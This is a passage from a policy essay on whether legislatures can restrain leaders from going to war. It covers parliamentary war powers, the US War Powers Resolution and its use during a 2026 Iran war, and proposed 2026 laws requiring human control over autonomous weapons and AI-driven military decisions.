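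Research on robots that choose their own actions is also mixed. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model of two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering the economic costs or raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is guaranteed. It also tested Russian public opinion and found that robots had no significant effect on support for a military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence. However, Russians may be reluctant to tell a pollster what they think of a war, and their answers about a hypothetical intervention are a weak guide to how they would react to real losses.

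Much of the other recent work asks whether people approve of a weapon, not whether they would support a war. A person could find autonomous weapons repugnant and still prefer a war that kills no one from their own town. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) adds that existing experiments are almost all American and often involve "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval. A ratifier deciding whether to fight another state would be considering an enemy far more able to retaliate.

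People seem to care about foreign civilians when told how many will die. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) reports an experiment in which Americans considered hypothetical strikes that varied randomly in weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian deaths. Expected deaths influenced support most, though people also firmly preferred some types of weapon to others, regardless of the results. Like Walsh's earlier finding, this counts against the idea that voters ignore costs that fall on foreigners. But a government asking for consent may have no reliable estimate of civilian deaths, or may prefer not to share it. Requiring the government to give the ratifier an estimate could therefore matter more as machines take over the fighting.

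Unmanned systems could make it easier to start a confrontation, but they can also make it easier not to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that it might kill 150 people and would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have found it harder to hold back if a pilot had died.

The strongest reply to the fear that machines will make war painless is that they protect soldiers but not civilians. Gartzke expects that an enemy with no soldiers to attack would target a country's leaders, supply lines, allies and population instead, to inflict the pain its government had used machines to avoid. He cites President Clinton's withdrawal from Somalia after 18 American deaths as a sign that even modest losses can persuade a powerful country to leave. If both sides had robot armies, the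 loser could still refuse to give in. The winner would then be tempted to destroy the factories that build new robots and, if that failed, to attack people.

A war between major powers could thus do great harm at home even if neither side lost a soldier. If the enemy could hit cities and power stations, a well-informed ratifier might have as much reason to refuse as when soldiers did the fighting. Gartzke's prediction comes from theory, however, and voters might notice that their soldiers were safe before they thought about the danger to themselves. The argument is also much weaker for wars against an enemy that cannot strike back, where machines are most likely to make consent easy to get.

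### How a ratifier might vote

The draft votes give a rough idea of how much a ratifier's own exposure could matter. Suppose 55 members of a 100-seat assembly would approve a war when none of them has family at risk. If every member had a son or daughter at risk, and this had the same effect as in Congress, support would drop by 7 to 11 votes, to between 44 and 48, and the motion would fail. A war with 70 supporters would still be approved. Exposure would therefore matter most when the vote was already close. The calculation assumes that people vote on war as American legislators voted on conscription, which no study has established.

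It also assumes that members have time to think about their families. Congress debated its draft bills before voting, and legislators knew their children's ages. Participants in the survey experiments read a short description of what was happening and who might die. A ratifier in a fast crisis might have only a disputed warning and no clear idea of the losses on either side. Refusing could also look like the more dangerous choice. In a war of choice abroad, a parent can protect a child by voting no, but a ratifier who believes missiles are about to hit their family's city might approve a first strike to save them. None of these studies measured how people vote when having more to lose is a reason to attack.

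## Have legislatures with a say over war restrained leaders?

Draft votes and survey experiments are only indirect evidence of how a ratifier would behave, but many legislatures already have some say over military action. Their rules differ most in what happens if members do nothing. In Germany, a mission normally cannot start without parliament's consent. In Britain, the government may go ahead without consent, but it usually feels obliged to seek it. In the United States, presidents have often started fighting on their own authority, leaving Congress to find a way to stop it.

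### Germany and Britain

In 1994, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before sending armed forces into action abroad. A 2005 law requires the government to submit a request stating the mission's purpose, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, duration and expected cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and it can withdraw its consent later. Consent usually lasts about a year, so a mission ends unless members vote to renew it.

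The court has enforced this rule against the government, but slowly. During the 2003 Iraq war, German crews flew on NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey without a parliamentary vote. In 2008 the court ruled that the government should have asked parliament for consent, because the flights could foreseeably have led the crews into fighting. The court was more lenient about an armed evacuation from Libya in 2011. It held that such missions need consent in principle, but that the government need not seek it afterwards if the mission ends before parliament can vote.

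In the three decades after the 1994 ruling, the Bundestag did not reject any requests. Its members may approve whatever the government wants, or governments may request only what they expect to get. Suppose a government considers ten missions, expects to lose the vote on four, and drops them. Parliament approves the other six, and its voting record looks like that of a parliament that would approve anything.

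A German chancellor can also put pressure on legislators by tying a vote on deployment to a vote of confidence in the government, as Gerhard Schröder did in November 2001 over sending troops to the campaign in Afghanistan. He won with 336 votes, two more than he needed. Some members of his coalition who disliked the deployment voted yes to save the government, while opposition members who favored it voted no because they wanted Schröder out. The Bundestag could have vetoed the deployment, but the vote was a poor measure of how many members wanted to send the troops.

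British ministers can legally go to war without asking parliament, because they exercise the Crown's power over the armed forces. Tony Blair nevertheless put the 2003 invasion of Iraq to a vote, which he won by 412 to 149. The 2011 Cabinet Manual, an official guide to how the government works, records a convention that the House of Commons should have a chance to debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency.

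The convention's main test came on August 29, 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus. David Cameron asked the Commons to support a military response in principle and promised a second vote before British forces took part. He lost 285 to 272, with 30 members of his own party voting against him. He immediately said he would respect the result. Two days later, President Obama announced he would ask Congress to approve American strikes. Neither chamber of Congress held a final vote, because Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons.

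No law forced Cameron to comply, so a convention can evidently restrain a leader who accepts it. But it did not stop Theresa May from joining American and French strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites without a vote in April 2018. She cited the need for speed and secrecy, and MPs debated the strikes afterward.

### Comparing many countries

Political scientists have compared countries that have parliamentary war powers with countries that don't, because a few famous votes cannot show whether these powers generally keep countries out of wars. Wolfgang Wagner, Dirk Peters and Cosima Glahn compiled a dataset of the rules on parliamentary war powers in 49 countries between 1989 and 2004, including whether the government needed parliament's consent before deploying troops.

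The best evidence for an effect comes from the 2003 Iraq war, which some European democracies joined and others avoided. Sandra Dieterich, Hartwig Hummel and Stefan Marschall found that countries whose parliaments had strong war powers tended to be less involved. In Patrick Mello's 2012 study of the same war, right-of-center governments tended to join when they faced neither a parliamentary veto nor constitutional limits on using force. The study also suggests that a parliamentary veto matters only if the members want to use it.

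Iraq may have been unusual, since the war was deeply unpopular in much of Europe. In a 2018 article, Wagner examined Western interventions from Kosovo to the campaign against the Islamic State and did not find that parliamentary vetoes generally kept countries out.

These comparisons have several weaknesses. Countries choose their own rules, and a public that is wary of war may produce both a strong parliament and a cautious government. A country's willingness to take part in operations can also shape its parliament's powers, as when Hungary loosened its approval rule for NATO operations in 2003, after joining the alliance. Researchers also have to classify each country by its formal rules, and those rules gave the Commons no veto in 2013. Governments may hold back for other reasons. In 2026 Britain reportedly refused an American request to use its bases for the attack on Iran because it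 thought the operation was probably illegal.

Most of the interventions were also coalition wars far from home that a small country could stay out of at little risk to itself. They are a poor guide to how a parliament would vote if its own country were under attack.

Studies of the United States avoid some of these problems, since the constitution stays the same while the membership of Congress changes. William Howell and Jon Pevehouse found that presidents after 1945 used major force less often when the opposing party held more seats. Minor uses of force showed no such pattern. Presidents may not consider how Congress will react to an operation that will end within days. The pattern for major force fits Mello's finding, since in both cases restraint depended on the ratifiers' politics as well as their formal powers.

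### The president's case for acting alone

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and to fund the armed forces, and makes the president their commander in chief. It does not say who decides on military action short of a declared war. Courts have mostly avoided the question, so the answer usually comes from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the president on the limits of presidential power.

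The Office of Legal Counsel's *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018) defends at length the strikes that Theresa May joined, in which 105 missiles hit three sites within a few minutes. The opinion concedes that the founders deliberately kept the president from taking the country into a full-scale war alone, but it holds that smaller operations are different, citing history as support. Presidents since George Washington have sent forces into action without prior approval, at least 125 times by one count, and Congress has mostly gone along. On this view, long practice that Congress accepts helps settle what the Constitution means.

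The office then asks whether the president could reasonably conclude that a proposed operation serves important national interests, and whether its "anticipated nature, scope and duration" would make it a war in the constitutional sense. Only long and substantial engagements are likely to count as war, typically those that expose American personnel to significant risk over a substantial period.

Almost any operation can pass the first part of this test. The accepted interests include protecting citizens, helping allies, preserving regional stability and relieving humanitarian disasters, and the office declines to judge their importance. The second part sets a limit, but the president's lawyers apply it, using the president's forecast of how the fighting will go. Jack Goldsmith, who once headed the office, calls its opinions on the use of force "famously promiscuously permissive" in Executive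 Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*.

A later opinion loosened the limit further. Before American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, the office justified the planned operation partly by comparing it with much larger ones. Scott Anderson, a former State Department lawyer, writes in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* (2026) that the office treated the deployments of 20,000 personnel to Bosnia and Haiti in the 1990s as precedents for acting without Congress, and used American casualties in Vietnam and Iraq to suggest what a war might look like. He objects that earlier opinions weighed several factors, while this one depends almost entirely on the danger to American troops. Under this test, a president with much stronger air power could do enormous damage to a weaker country without needing approval, and approval will be required even less often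 as machines replace soldiers.

The argument from history also has a weakness, because if Congress's silence helps create the president's authority, its open opposition should reduce that authority. But before 2026, Congress had never managed to pass the kind of directive that would test this.

### The War Powers Resolution, step by step

Congress tried to regain control in 1973, while American aircraft were bombing Cambodia without its authorization. It passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. The resolution is a statute, despite its name. It works in three stages.

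1. **The report.** The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent.
2. **The clock.** The president must stop using those forces within 60 days of the report, or of the date on which it was due if that is earlier, unless Congress authorizes the operation or extends the deadline. The president can take up to 30 more days if this is necessary to withdraw the troops safely.
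3. **The directive.** At any time during unauthorized hostilities abroad, Congress can order the forces home by concurrent resolution. Both chambers vote on a concurrent resolution, but it does not go to the president, who therefore cannot veto it.

The clock resembles Germany's rule because the president is supposed to stop if Congress does nothing. The directive let Congress act sooner by a simple majority.

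The Supreme Court undermined the directive in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had decided to let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the country. A statute allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such decisions, and the House did so. The Court struck down this power, holding that Congress can change people's legal rights or duties only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president to sign or veto.

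A directive under the War Powers Resolution passes both chambers but does not go to the president, so most lawyers think it fails the same test. No court has ruled on this. Some scholars think the Supreme Court could treat war differently, since the Constitution gives Congress its own war powers.

Congress responded in 1983 by creating a fast Senate procedure for joint resolutions, which do go to the president and have the force of law. But a president who wants to continue a war will veto one, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. The 1973 law was supposed to let a bare majority end a war, but after *Chadha* a president may need the support of only a little more than a third of one chamber to keep fighting.

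The 60-day clock has weakened too, mainly because the law does not define "hostilities". The Obama administration argued that its limited air campaign in Libya did not amount to hostilities. Other administrations have divided a conflict into separate episodes, each with its own 60 days, which critics call salami-slicing. If a pause resets the clock, a president can fight for 50 days, stop, and start again without reaching the deadline.

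Many operations end before the clock matters. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* draws on a review of unclassified reports to Congress since 1973. Nearly 40 of them described actual or imminent hostilities that the president presented as a rescue, a response to a threat, or protection for Americans. In 30 of these cases, the operation ended within one or two days, before the president had filed the report. Some were evacuations that few people would want to delay for a vote. Still, for operations this short, the law in effect gives Congress only the right to be told afterwards.

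### The 2026 war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran without authorization from Congress. Their opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and more than 40 senior officials. President Trump reported the attack to Congress on March 2, citing his own constitutional authority. Under the War Powers Resolution, he then had 60 days, until May 1, to end the hostilities unless Congress authorized them.

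The two sides began a ceasefire on April 7. Six days later, the United States started blockading Iranian ports, and on April 19 its forces fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine. On May 1, instead of withdrawing or asking for approval, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since the ceasefire began.

This argument is hard to accept because the law covers imminent hostilities as well as actual shooting. Courts and the executive branch have long regarded a blockade as an act of war, and Trump was threatening to resume the bombing at any moment. At a May 29 expert discussion summarized in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*, former White House lawyer Tess Bridgeman argued that the clock had never stopped. Three days after the letter, the Navy began an operation to protect shipping in the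 Strait of Hormuz, and American and Iranian forces were soon firing at each other again.

Meanwhile, members of Congress kept forcing votes on withdrawal, but lost all of them in the first two months, some very narrowly. Passing the 60-day deadline then helped change a few minds. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, began voting for withdrawal because, she said, continuing past 60 days was unlawful. On May 19, a Senate majority voted to advance a withdrawal measure for the first time.

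On June 3 the House passed House Concurrent Resolution 86, which told the president to remove American forces from hostilities with Iran, except those needed to defend the United States or its partners against imminent attack. The Senate agreed on June 23. *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (CBS News, 2026) reports that no such measure had passed both chambers before. According to *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026), the House had passed such directives over Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020, but the Senate had never adopted one.

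| Date in 2026 | Chamber | For withdrawal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | House | 213 | 214 | Failed |
| April 30 | Senate | 47 | 50 | Failed |
| May 19 | Senate | 50 | 47 | Joint resolution advanced |
| June 3 | House | 215 | 208 | Concurrent Resolution 86 passed |
| June 23 | Senate | 50 | 48 | Concurrent Resolution 86 passed |
| September 24 | Senate | 49 | 50 | Failed |
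| November 19 | Senate | 48 | 51 | Concurrent Resolution 93 failed |

Trump did not comply. He declared the ceasefire over, reimposed the blockade and resumed bombing. According to Just Security, the administration seemed to treat the new strikes as separate hostilities with a fresh 60-day clock. In July the House adopted another measure against the war, but the Senate rejected a separate one soon after.

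Another Iran war powers resolution failed in the Senate on September 24. DeCamp (2026) noted in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* that it gained one new Republican supporter, Thom Tillis, who was not running for re-election. One Democrat voted against it and another was absent. The absent senator's vote would only have produced a tie, which would also have defeated the resolution.

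The same day, NIAC Action, an Iranian-American advocacy group, sued Trump, arguing that the war was unconstitutional without approval by Congress, according to Gardenswartz (2026), in *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*.

On November 3, voters handed the Republicans sweeping defeats in the midterm elections, largely out of frustration with the war and the higher prices it had caused. But the outgoing Senate still had a Republican majority, and sixteen days later it rejected House Concurrent Resolution 93, a second directive that the House had passed in September. Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026) lists only three Republicans in favor, with Tillis no longer among them. By then, according to Senator Tim Kaine, the war had killed dozens of American troops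 and injured hundreds.

### Why the war continued

Many critics blame the default, under which a war continues unless Congress can stop it. In Germany a government that loses a vote has to bring its soldiers home, but Trump lost in both chambers and continued the war. The June majorities against him fell short of the two thirds needed to stop him, by 75 votes in the House and 17 in the Senate. Just Security argues that this reverses the Constitution, under which a majority should have to approve a war, because now "a supermajority is required to stop the President". Healy (2026), in *The Senate's failure to rein in Trump on Iran*, argues that the affair showed how little practical power Congress retains over its most important decision.

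This account convincingly explains what happened after June 23, when Congress had made up its mind but its decision had no practical force. It explains the earlier months less well. If Trump had needed consent before February 28, a Congress controlled by his own party might well have given it. Whether it would have can't be inferred from the withdrawal votes, since a senator could oppose starting a war and still think that leaving in the middle of it would be worse. Senator Lisa Murkowski tried to introduce an authorization with measures of success and criteria for ending the war, so a vote beforehand might have produced a narrower war even if it did not prevent one.

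In November, party loyalty mattered at least as much as the rules. Fifty Republican senators voted against withdrawal even though their party had just lost an election partly because of the war. If the default had been withdrawal, they would have had to vote for the war openly, but they would still have supported it. Mello's comparison of parliaments during the Iraq war also suggests that party loyalty limits what such rules can do.

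In *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (2026), Anderson argues that critics underrate the law and that presidents make an effort to appear to obey it. Trump called the law unconstitutional but still sent the required report, claimed that the fighting had ended before the deadline, and presented later operations as separate and defensive. Anderson thinks presidents take this care because they could lose in court and need money from Congress.

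The legal risk is that a judge might one day narrow the president's powers. Judges have usually dismissed lawsuits over war powers, but several have suggested that they might act if Congress as a whole clearly opposed the president. Anderson argues that a concurrent resolution is good evidence of this opposition, even if it lacks the force of law. It also weakens the executive branch's constitutional case, which depends on Congress having gone along. Under a framework the Supreme Court often uses, a president has the least authority when defying Congress's will.

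A lawsuit must also come from someone who has suffered a specific injury. Individual members of Congress usually don't qualify. Soldiers sent to the war have the strongest claim, but their commanders can end a case by reassigning them, and professional soldiers may fear that suing would hurt their careers. An advocacy group such as NIAC Action may find it harder to show such an injury.

Congress has restrained presidents before by controlling spending. In 1973 it prohibited spending on the bombing of Cambodia, which eventually forced Nixon to stop. During Trump's first term, majorities in both chambers opposed American involvement in the war in Yemen. They could not override his veto, but they put limits on the operation into defense bills that he needed to sign. Douglas Kriner's book *After the Rubicon* (2010) found that opposition in Congress tends to shorten American military operations,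 even when it does not legally compel the president to end them. Goldsmith is less encouraged by this history, saying that Congress and the public have reined in presidents only rarely, and usually after a disaster, as in Vietnam, Lebanon and Somalia.

The war with Iran has so far given Anderson's argument mixed support. As he predicted, more Republicans broke with Trump after the deadline, and by September PBS News' *Senate to vote on war powers resolution to halt military action* (2026) reported further defections as the election approached. Senators opposed to the war also blocked a floor vote on the annual defense bill. But the bombing resumed after the directive, despite the threat of a lawsuit. Anderson had allowed for this in May, when he wrote that nothing would stop Trump if he decided to restart major operations the next day. The pressure he describes builds over months, while people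 are already dying, so it can help to end a war but is much less able to prevent one.

The midterm results are weak evidence for the power of the votes in Congress. Voters were angry about the war and its effect on prices, and they might have punished Republicans just as severely if Congress had never voted. But the votes showed which members supported the war, and this may have helped voters decide whom to blame.

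Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they will still need Republican help to override a veto or overcome a Senate filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to defeat. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, concludes that they will have to wait for legislation that gives them leverage over Trump's use of the veto. Spending bills are an obvious candidate, but presidents and some judges have treated money for a war as a sign that Congress consents to it, even though the 1973 law tries to rule this out. Unless members state in the bill that it does not authorize the war, a vote to supply troops who are already fighting could later count as authorization.

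## Can legislative approval reach decisions made by AI?

Congress knew from the start that there was a war with Iran and who had ordered it. But software that strikes back at a foreign network by itself could draw its country into a conflict before any leader decided to enter it, leaving the legislature with no order to approve or reject.

### Delegating the decision to a machine

Deeks argues that when a system starts using force by itself, somebody made the decision earlier. *Delegating War Initiation to Machines* (2024) suggests that a state that lets a system do this may in effect have delegated the decision to go to war. Deeks gives two examples in a UVA Law interview, *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. A state might let its nuclear command system judge that an attack is imminent and launch. Or it might let its cyber defenses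 respond to an attack on a military base by activating implants, programs planted beforehand in the attacker's systems, to cause physical damage.

If letting AI make these decisions is delegation, it raises the same legal questions as delegation to people, including whether the president may hand over the power and whether Congress may forbid it or at least require to be told. President Eisenhower authorized seven military officials to launch nuclear weapons, and recent presidents have let the military carry out offensive cyber operations without approving each one. Deeks's *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* describes the drawbacks of such arrangements. The person who receives the power may not use it as the president would have. Subordinates are usually less alert to the full range of foreign policy concerns, and when the power goes to someone below the secretary of defense, control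 passes from civilians to the military. Voters may also be unable to tell whom to hold responsible, especially if the delegation is secret.

Letting a machine decide how to respond adds further problems, because governments have said they would judge whether a cyber operation amounts to an armed attack partly by who did it and what they intended. In 2020 Deeks thought it virtually impossible for an autonomous system to assess intent before responding. AI has become far more capable since then, but an attacker who hides behind someone else's server is still trying to deceive the person or system making the judgment.

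One could argue that a machine decides nothing, and that whoever switches it on has made a conditional decision, much as an army does when it lays mines. That seems right for a simple automatic trigger, where the operator knows what will set it off and what will follow. It is less convincing when the system chooses among responses. Deeks sees the danger in systems that depart from what a human would have decided. Either way, the last human decision comes before deployment, so a legislature that wants a say must have it by then.

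Legislatures have also given away much of this decision. *Delegating War Powers*, a history of the American practice, points out that when Congress authorized the wars in Vietnam, the Persian Gulf, Afghanistan and Iraq, it let the president decide each time whether to start fighting. The Supreme Court allows Congress to delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" for using it. That standard is very easy to meet, although several justices have wanted to tighten it. If Congress passed another open-ended authorization and the president then relied on an autonomous system, the decision would have passed from the legislature to the president and then to the machine, and the legislators' vote might have decided little.

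### Why existing war powers miss it

Most war powers rules are about soldiers. Parliaments in countries such as Germany, Denmark and Sweden vote on sending troops abroad, but a cyber exchange doesn't require any deployment. The War Powers Resolution has the same limitation, and Deeks thinks it clearly would not apply to most cyber operations. The Justice Department's constitutional test is also poorly suited to them because it depends heavily on the danger to American troops. Deeks quotes the legal scholar Matthew Waxman, who wrote that if war powers exist mainly because of "the risks to American blood", cyberattacks "would barely register at all". These rules might start to apply if a cyber exchange led to shooting, but legislators would then be voting on a conflict already under way.

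Exceptions for sudden attacks widen the gap. Deeks lists such exceptions in the constitutions of Sweden, the Netherlands, Estonia, Slovenia and Turkey, and American courts have long recognized a presidential power to repel attacks. When a parliament deals mainly with planned deployments, such an exception matters only occasionally. But a system built to respond to attacks acts only when it detects one, so a government could claim the exception for everything the system does.

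Legislators are then left with reports after the event, which can arrive too late or be hard to understand. American law commonly sets a 48-hour deadline for such reports, and two states could escalate a long way in that time, particularly if both use autonomous systems. Legislators may also not know what to ask about. Congress struggled for months to see the classified memorandum that set out how the executive approves offensive cyber operations.

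Even officials who want to report accurately may fail. In 2013 the US director of national intelligence said the NSA had misdescribed a telephone surveillance program to the court that supervised it because the technology was complex and different parts of the agency lacked a shared understanding of it. If the NSA could not describe its own system correctly, Deeks reasons, legislators would struggle to understand an autonomous cyber weapon. Journalists would be less help than usual because they would have no war zone to visit.

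Deeks also worries that officials outside the military, such as diplomats and government lawyers, may lose influence to the programmers and cyber operators who understand the tools. But she sees an opportunity too, because designers have to settle much of what an autonomous system may do before anyone uses it. That gives other agencies time to take part, which they usually don't have when a commander makes a decision in the field. A legislature could use the same period to set conditions.

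### The American cyber statutes

Congress has already given one limited form of advance consent. Section 1642 of the defense act for 2019 applies if the president and the secretary of defense determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting "an active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the US government or people. They may then authorize the secretary, acting through the head of US Cyber Command, to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" to disrupt, defeat and deter the attacks. The legal scholar Robert Chesney, whom Deeks cites, regards this as a very narrow authorization to use military force.

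This authority resembles a standing authorization. Deeks thinks its list of four countries could restrain autonomous systems, since the government has to know who is attacking. A system that relied on the authority could respond only to attacks bearing those countries' signatures. She also sees a danger in naming the countries, because another state could disguise its attack as Russian or Iranian to provoke a fight.

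The section lists the countries whose attacks the military may answer, but it permits action in "foreign cyberspace," which is not confined to those countries' own networks. The wording therefore seems to allow a proportional strike on a hijacked server in a neutral country. The president and the secretary also make their finding about a whole campaign, so a single finding could cover many automated responses. If an attack came from an unlisted country, the president might claim authority to respond without a statute.

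As Deeks described the law in 2020, the secretary had to report operations under section 1642 to the congressional defense committees within 48 hours and include them in a quarterly report. A separate statute required notice within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations intended to have effects anywhere the United States was not already involved in hostilities. It covered those with a medium or high probability of political retaliation, detection or collateral effects. Congress had expanded its cyber briefing rules twice in the preceding years, so these details may have changed since.

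The notice statute covers operations based on how likely they are to cause trouble with another country, regardless of how many soldiers are involved. That makes it a much better guide to possible escalation decisions than the War Powers Resolution. But the report comes after the operation and gives the committees no power to approve or refuse anything.

Deeks proposed sending the section 1642 reports to the intelligence and foreign affairs committees as well, and requiring the reports for sensitive operations against any country. She was less keen on a proposal to extend the War Powers Resolution to any military capability, including a cyber tool, that violates another state's sovereignty. She thought the proposal might cover too many operations and that a president would probably veto it. Her suggestions for limits on the systems themselves go further, since they would apply before deployment.

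### What the 2026 bills would require

The Pentagon's use of AI in Venezuela and Iran prompted members of Congress to introduce several bills in 2026. The most demanding of them is Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it would in effect prohibit fully autonomous weapons, with four exceptions:

- semi-autonomous systems whose targets an operator selects
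- supervised systems that defend a particular site or vehicle against saturation attacks
- surface-to-air missile interception
- non-lethal uses that involve no physical force

For anything else, the secretary of defense would have to ask Congress for a joint resolution that names the system before the military could field it. PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation, describes a fast procedure: a member must introduce the resolution within 30 days, committees have 20 days to act, and the Senate may debate it for at most ten hours, without amendments. The approval would expire after three years unless the secretary renewed it.

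This procedure reverses the default that let the Iran war continue. If Congress did nothing, the military could not field the weapon, and a majority in either chamber could refuse approval. The procedure also avoids the *Chadha* problem.

Congress would be approving a weapon, but the president would still decide when to use it and against whom. A system like MonsterMind might not need a vote in Congress, since software that disables a server could qualify as non-lethal and non-physical. It would probably fall under the bill's weaker rule for "high-consequence" applications, which include AI that supports cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's own networks. A Pentagon official who ranks at least as high as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must ratify these applications and confirm in writing that the department has done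 the required testing, legal review and planning for failures.

Congress would get 15 days' notice of such an application or, in "extraordinary circumstances", notice up to 48 hours after deployment. The duty to notify applies to the first deployment of each category, so a second system of the same kind might not require notice. The anthropologist Roberto González, in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, questions the choice of who ratifies. Under Secretary Emil Michael, a former Uber executive and a strong advocate of military AI, is one official who could sign. He might know the technology well, but he would be a poor check on a department that wanted to use it.

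Gillibrand introduced the bill on June 2, and the U.S. Senate text records its referral to the Armed Services Committee. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reports that no other senator had cosponsored it at that point and that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defense bill.

Other proposals concern individual strikes. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Operators would have to assess whether the system's outputs comply with American and international law. Designating a commander would make it easier to find the person responsible after an unlawful strike, but that commander could answer for a whole class of engagements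 without having approved each one.

In the House, two Democrats and a Republican introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* quotes its main requirement, that any intentionally lethal use of such a weapon be subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". If the "or" means oversight alone is enough, a supervisor who only watches the system could satisfy the law, and nobody would have to consent to a strike. The bill is stricter about AI advice, since for five years commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. Missile defense would be exempt.

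The proposals also differ on who may grant exceptions for autonomous weapons. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the secretary of defense waive its limits in extraordinary circumstances if the system made no more errors than a trained human. A bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed would exempt some supervised systems that the secretary considers safer and more reliable, as long as Congress is notified and does not object. If Congress did nothing, their bill would allow the weapon, while Gillibrand's would block it. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, told Responsible Statecraft that Congress should have to vote in favor of any weapon that could kill civilians with little human intervention.

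The 2027 defense bill is the most likely of these measures to become law, because Congress passes a defense bill every year. The Senate committee finished its version on June 10. It follows the Coons–Reed bill closely and, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The bill would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", including the ability to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. The Pentagon would sort systems into two tiers of risk, each with its own required level of human judgment.

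The committee's version would also prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It leaves out Gillibrand's proposal to stop AI from choosing nuclear targets. It also drops the waiver in Slotkin's bill, which makes its ban on autonomous weapons using lethal force without appropriate human judgment firmer than hers. But neither the Arms Control Association nor Just Security describes a requirement for Congress to vote before the military fields a particular weapon.

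The House version would extend the autonomous weapons directive to planning tools. Its section 1524 covers AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force. This includes AI's advisory role, which most of the other proposals treat only lightly, but the House version leaves more to the Pentagon, which would write its own rules.

By the end of July, the House had passed its defense bill, while senators opposed to the Iran war were holding up a floor vote on the Senate's version, as Ioanes (2026) reported in *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published on October 22, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards. In an undated update, POGO, a watchdog group, described the bill as almost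 done.

| Measure | Who must approve or answer for it | What it covers | Weapon, strike or war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand bill, autonomous weapons | Congress, by joint resolution | A named system before fielding | Weapon |
| Gillibrand bill, high-consequence AI | A senior Pentagon official | An application before deployment | Weapon or support tool |
| HALO Act | A designated commander | Each engagement or class of engagements | Strike |
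| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | A human who oversees or approves | Intentionally lethal uses | Strike |
| Senate defense bill | Commanders and operators | Autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting | Weapon and strike |
| House defense bill | The Pentagon, through its own directive | Autonomous weapons and AI advice on force | Weapon and strike |

None of these measures would give Congress a vote on going to war. Even if all of them had been in force on February 28, 2026, President Trump could still have started the Iran campaign without asking Congress. The measures might have changed how the military checked the more than 1,000 targets it selected in the first day of the campaign. One strike during this period hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized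 AI* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its findings, and it is unclear whether AI contributed.

A vote on a weapon is most like a vote on war when the weapon could start one. Legislators would then need to know which countries it might strike and how those countries would probably respond. According to PolicyRisk, a request under Gillibrand's bill would have to cover military necessity, operational limits, compliance with the law of war, risks and human judgment. The section on risks could include the danger of escalation, but a department eager to field the weapon might limit it to technical failures.

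### May Congress forbid delegation to a machine?

A president might argue that Congress has no power to impose such rules. In *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?*, Deeks and Waxman (2023) set out the arguments using a draft bill by Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues. The bill would have prohibited spending federal money to use an autonomous system without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. The ban would have applied even if an enemy had struck first.

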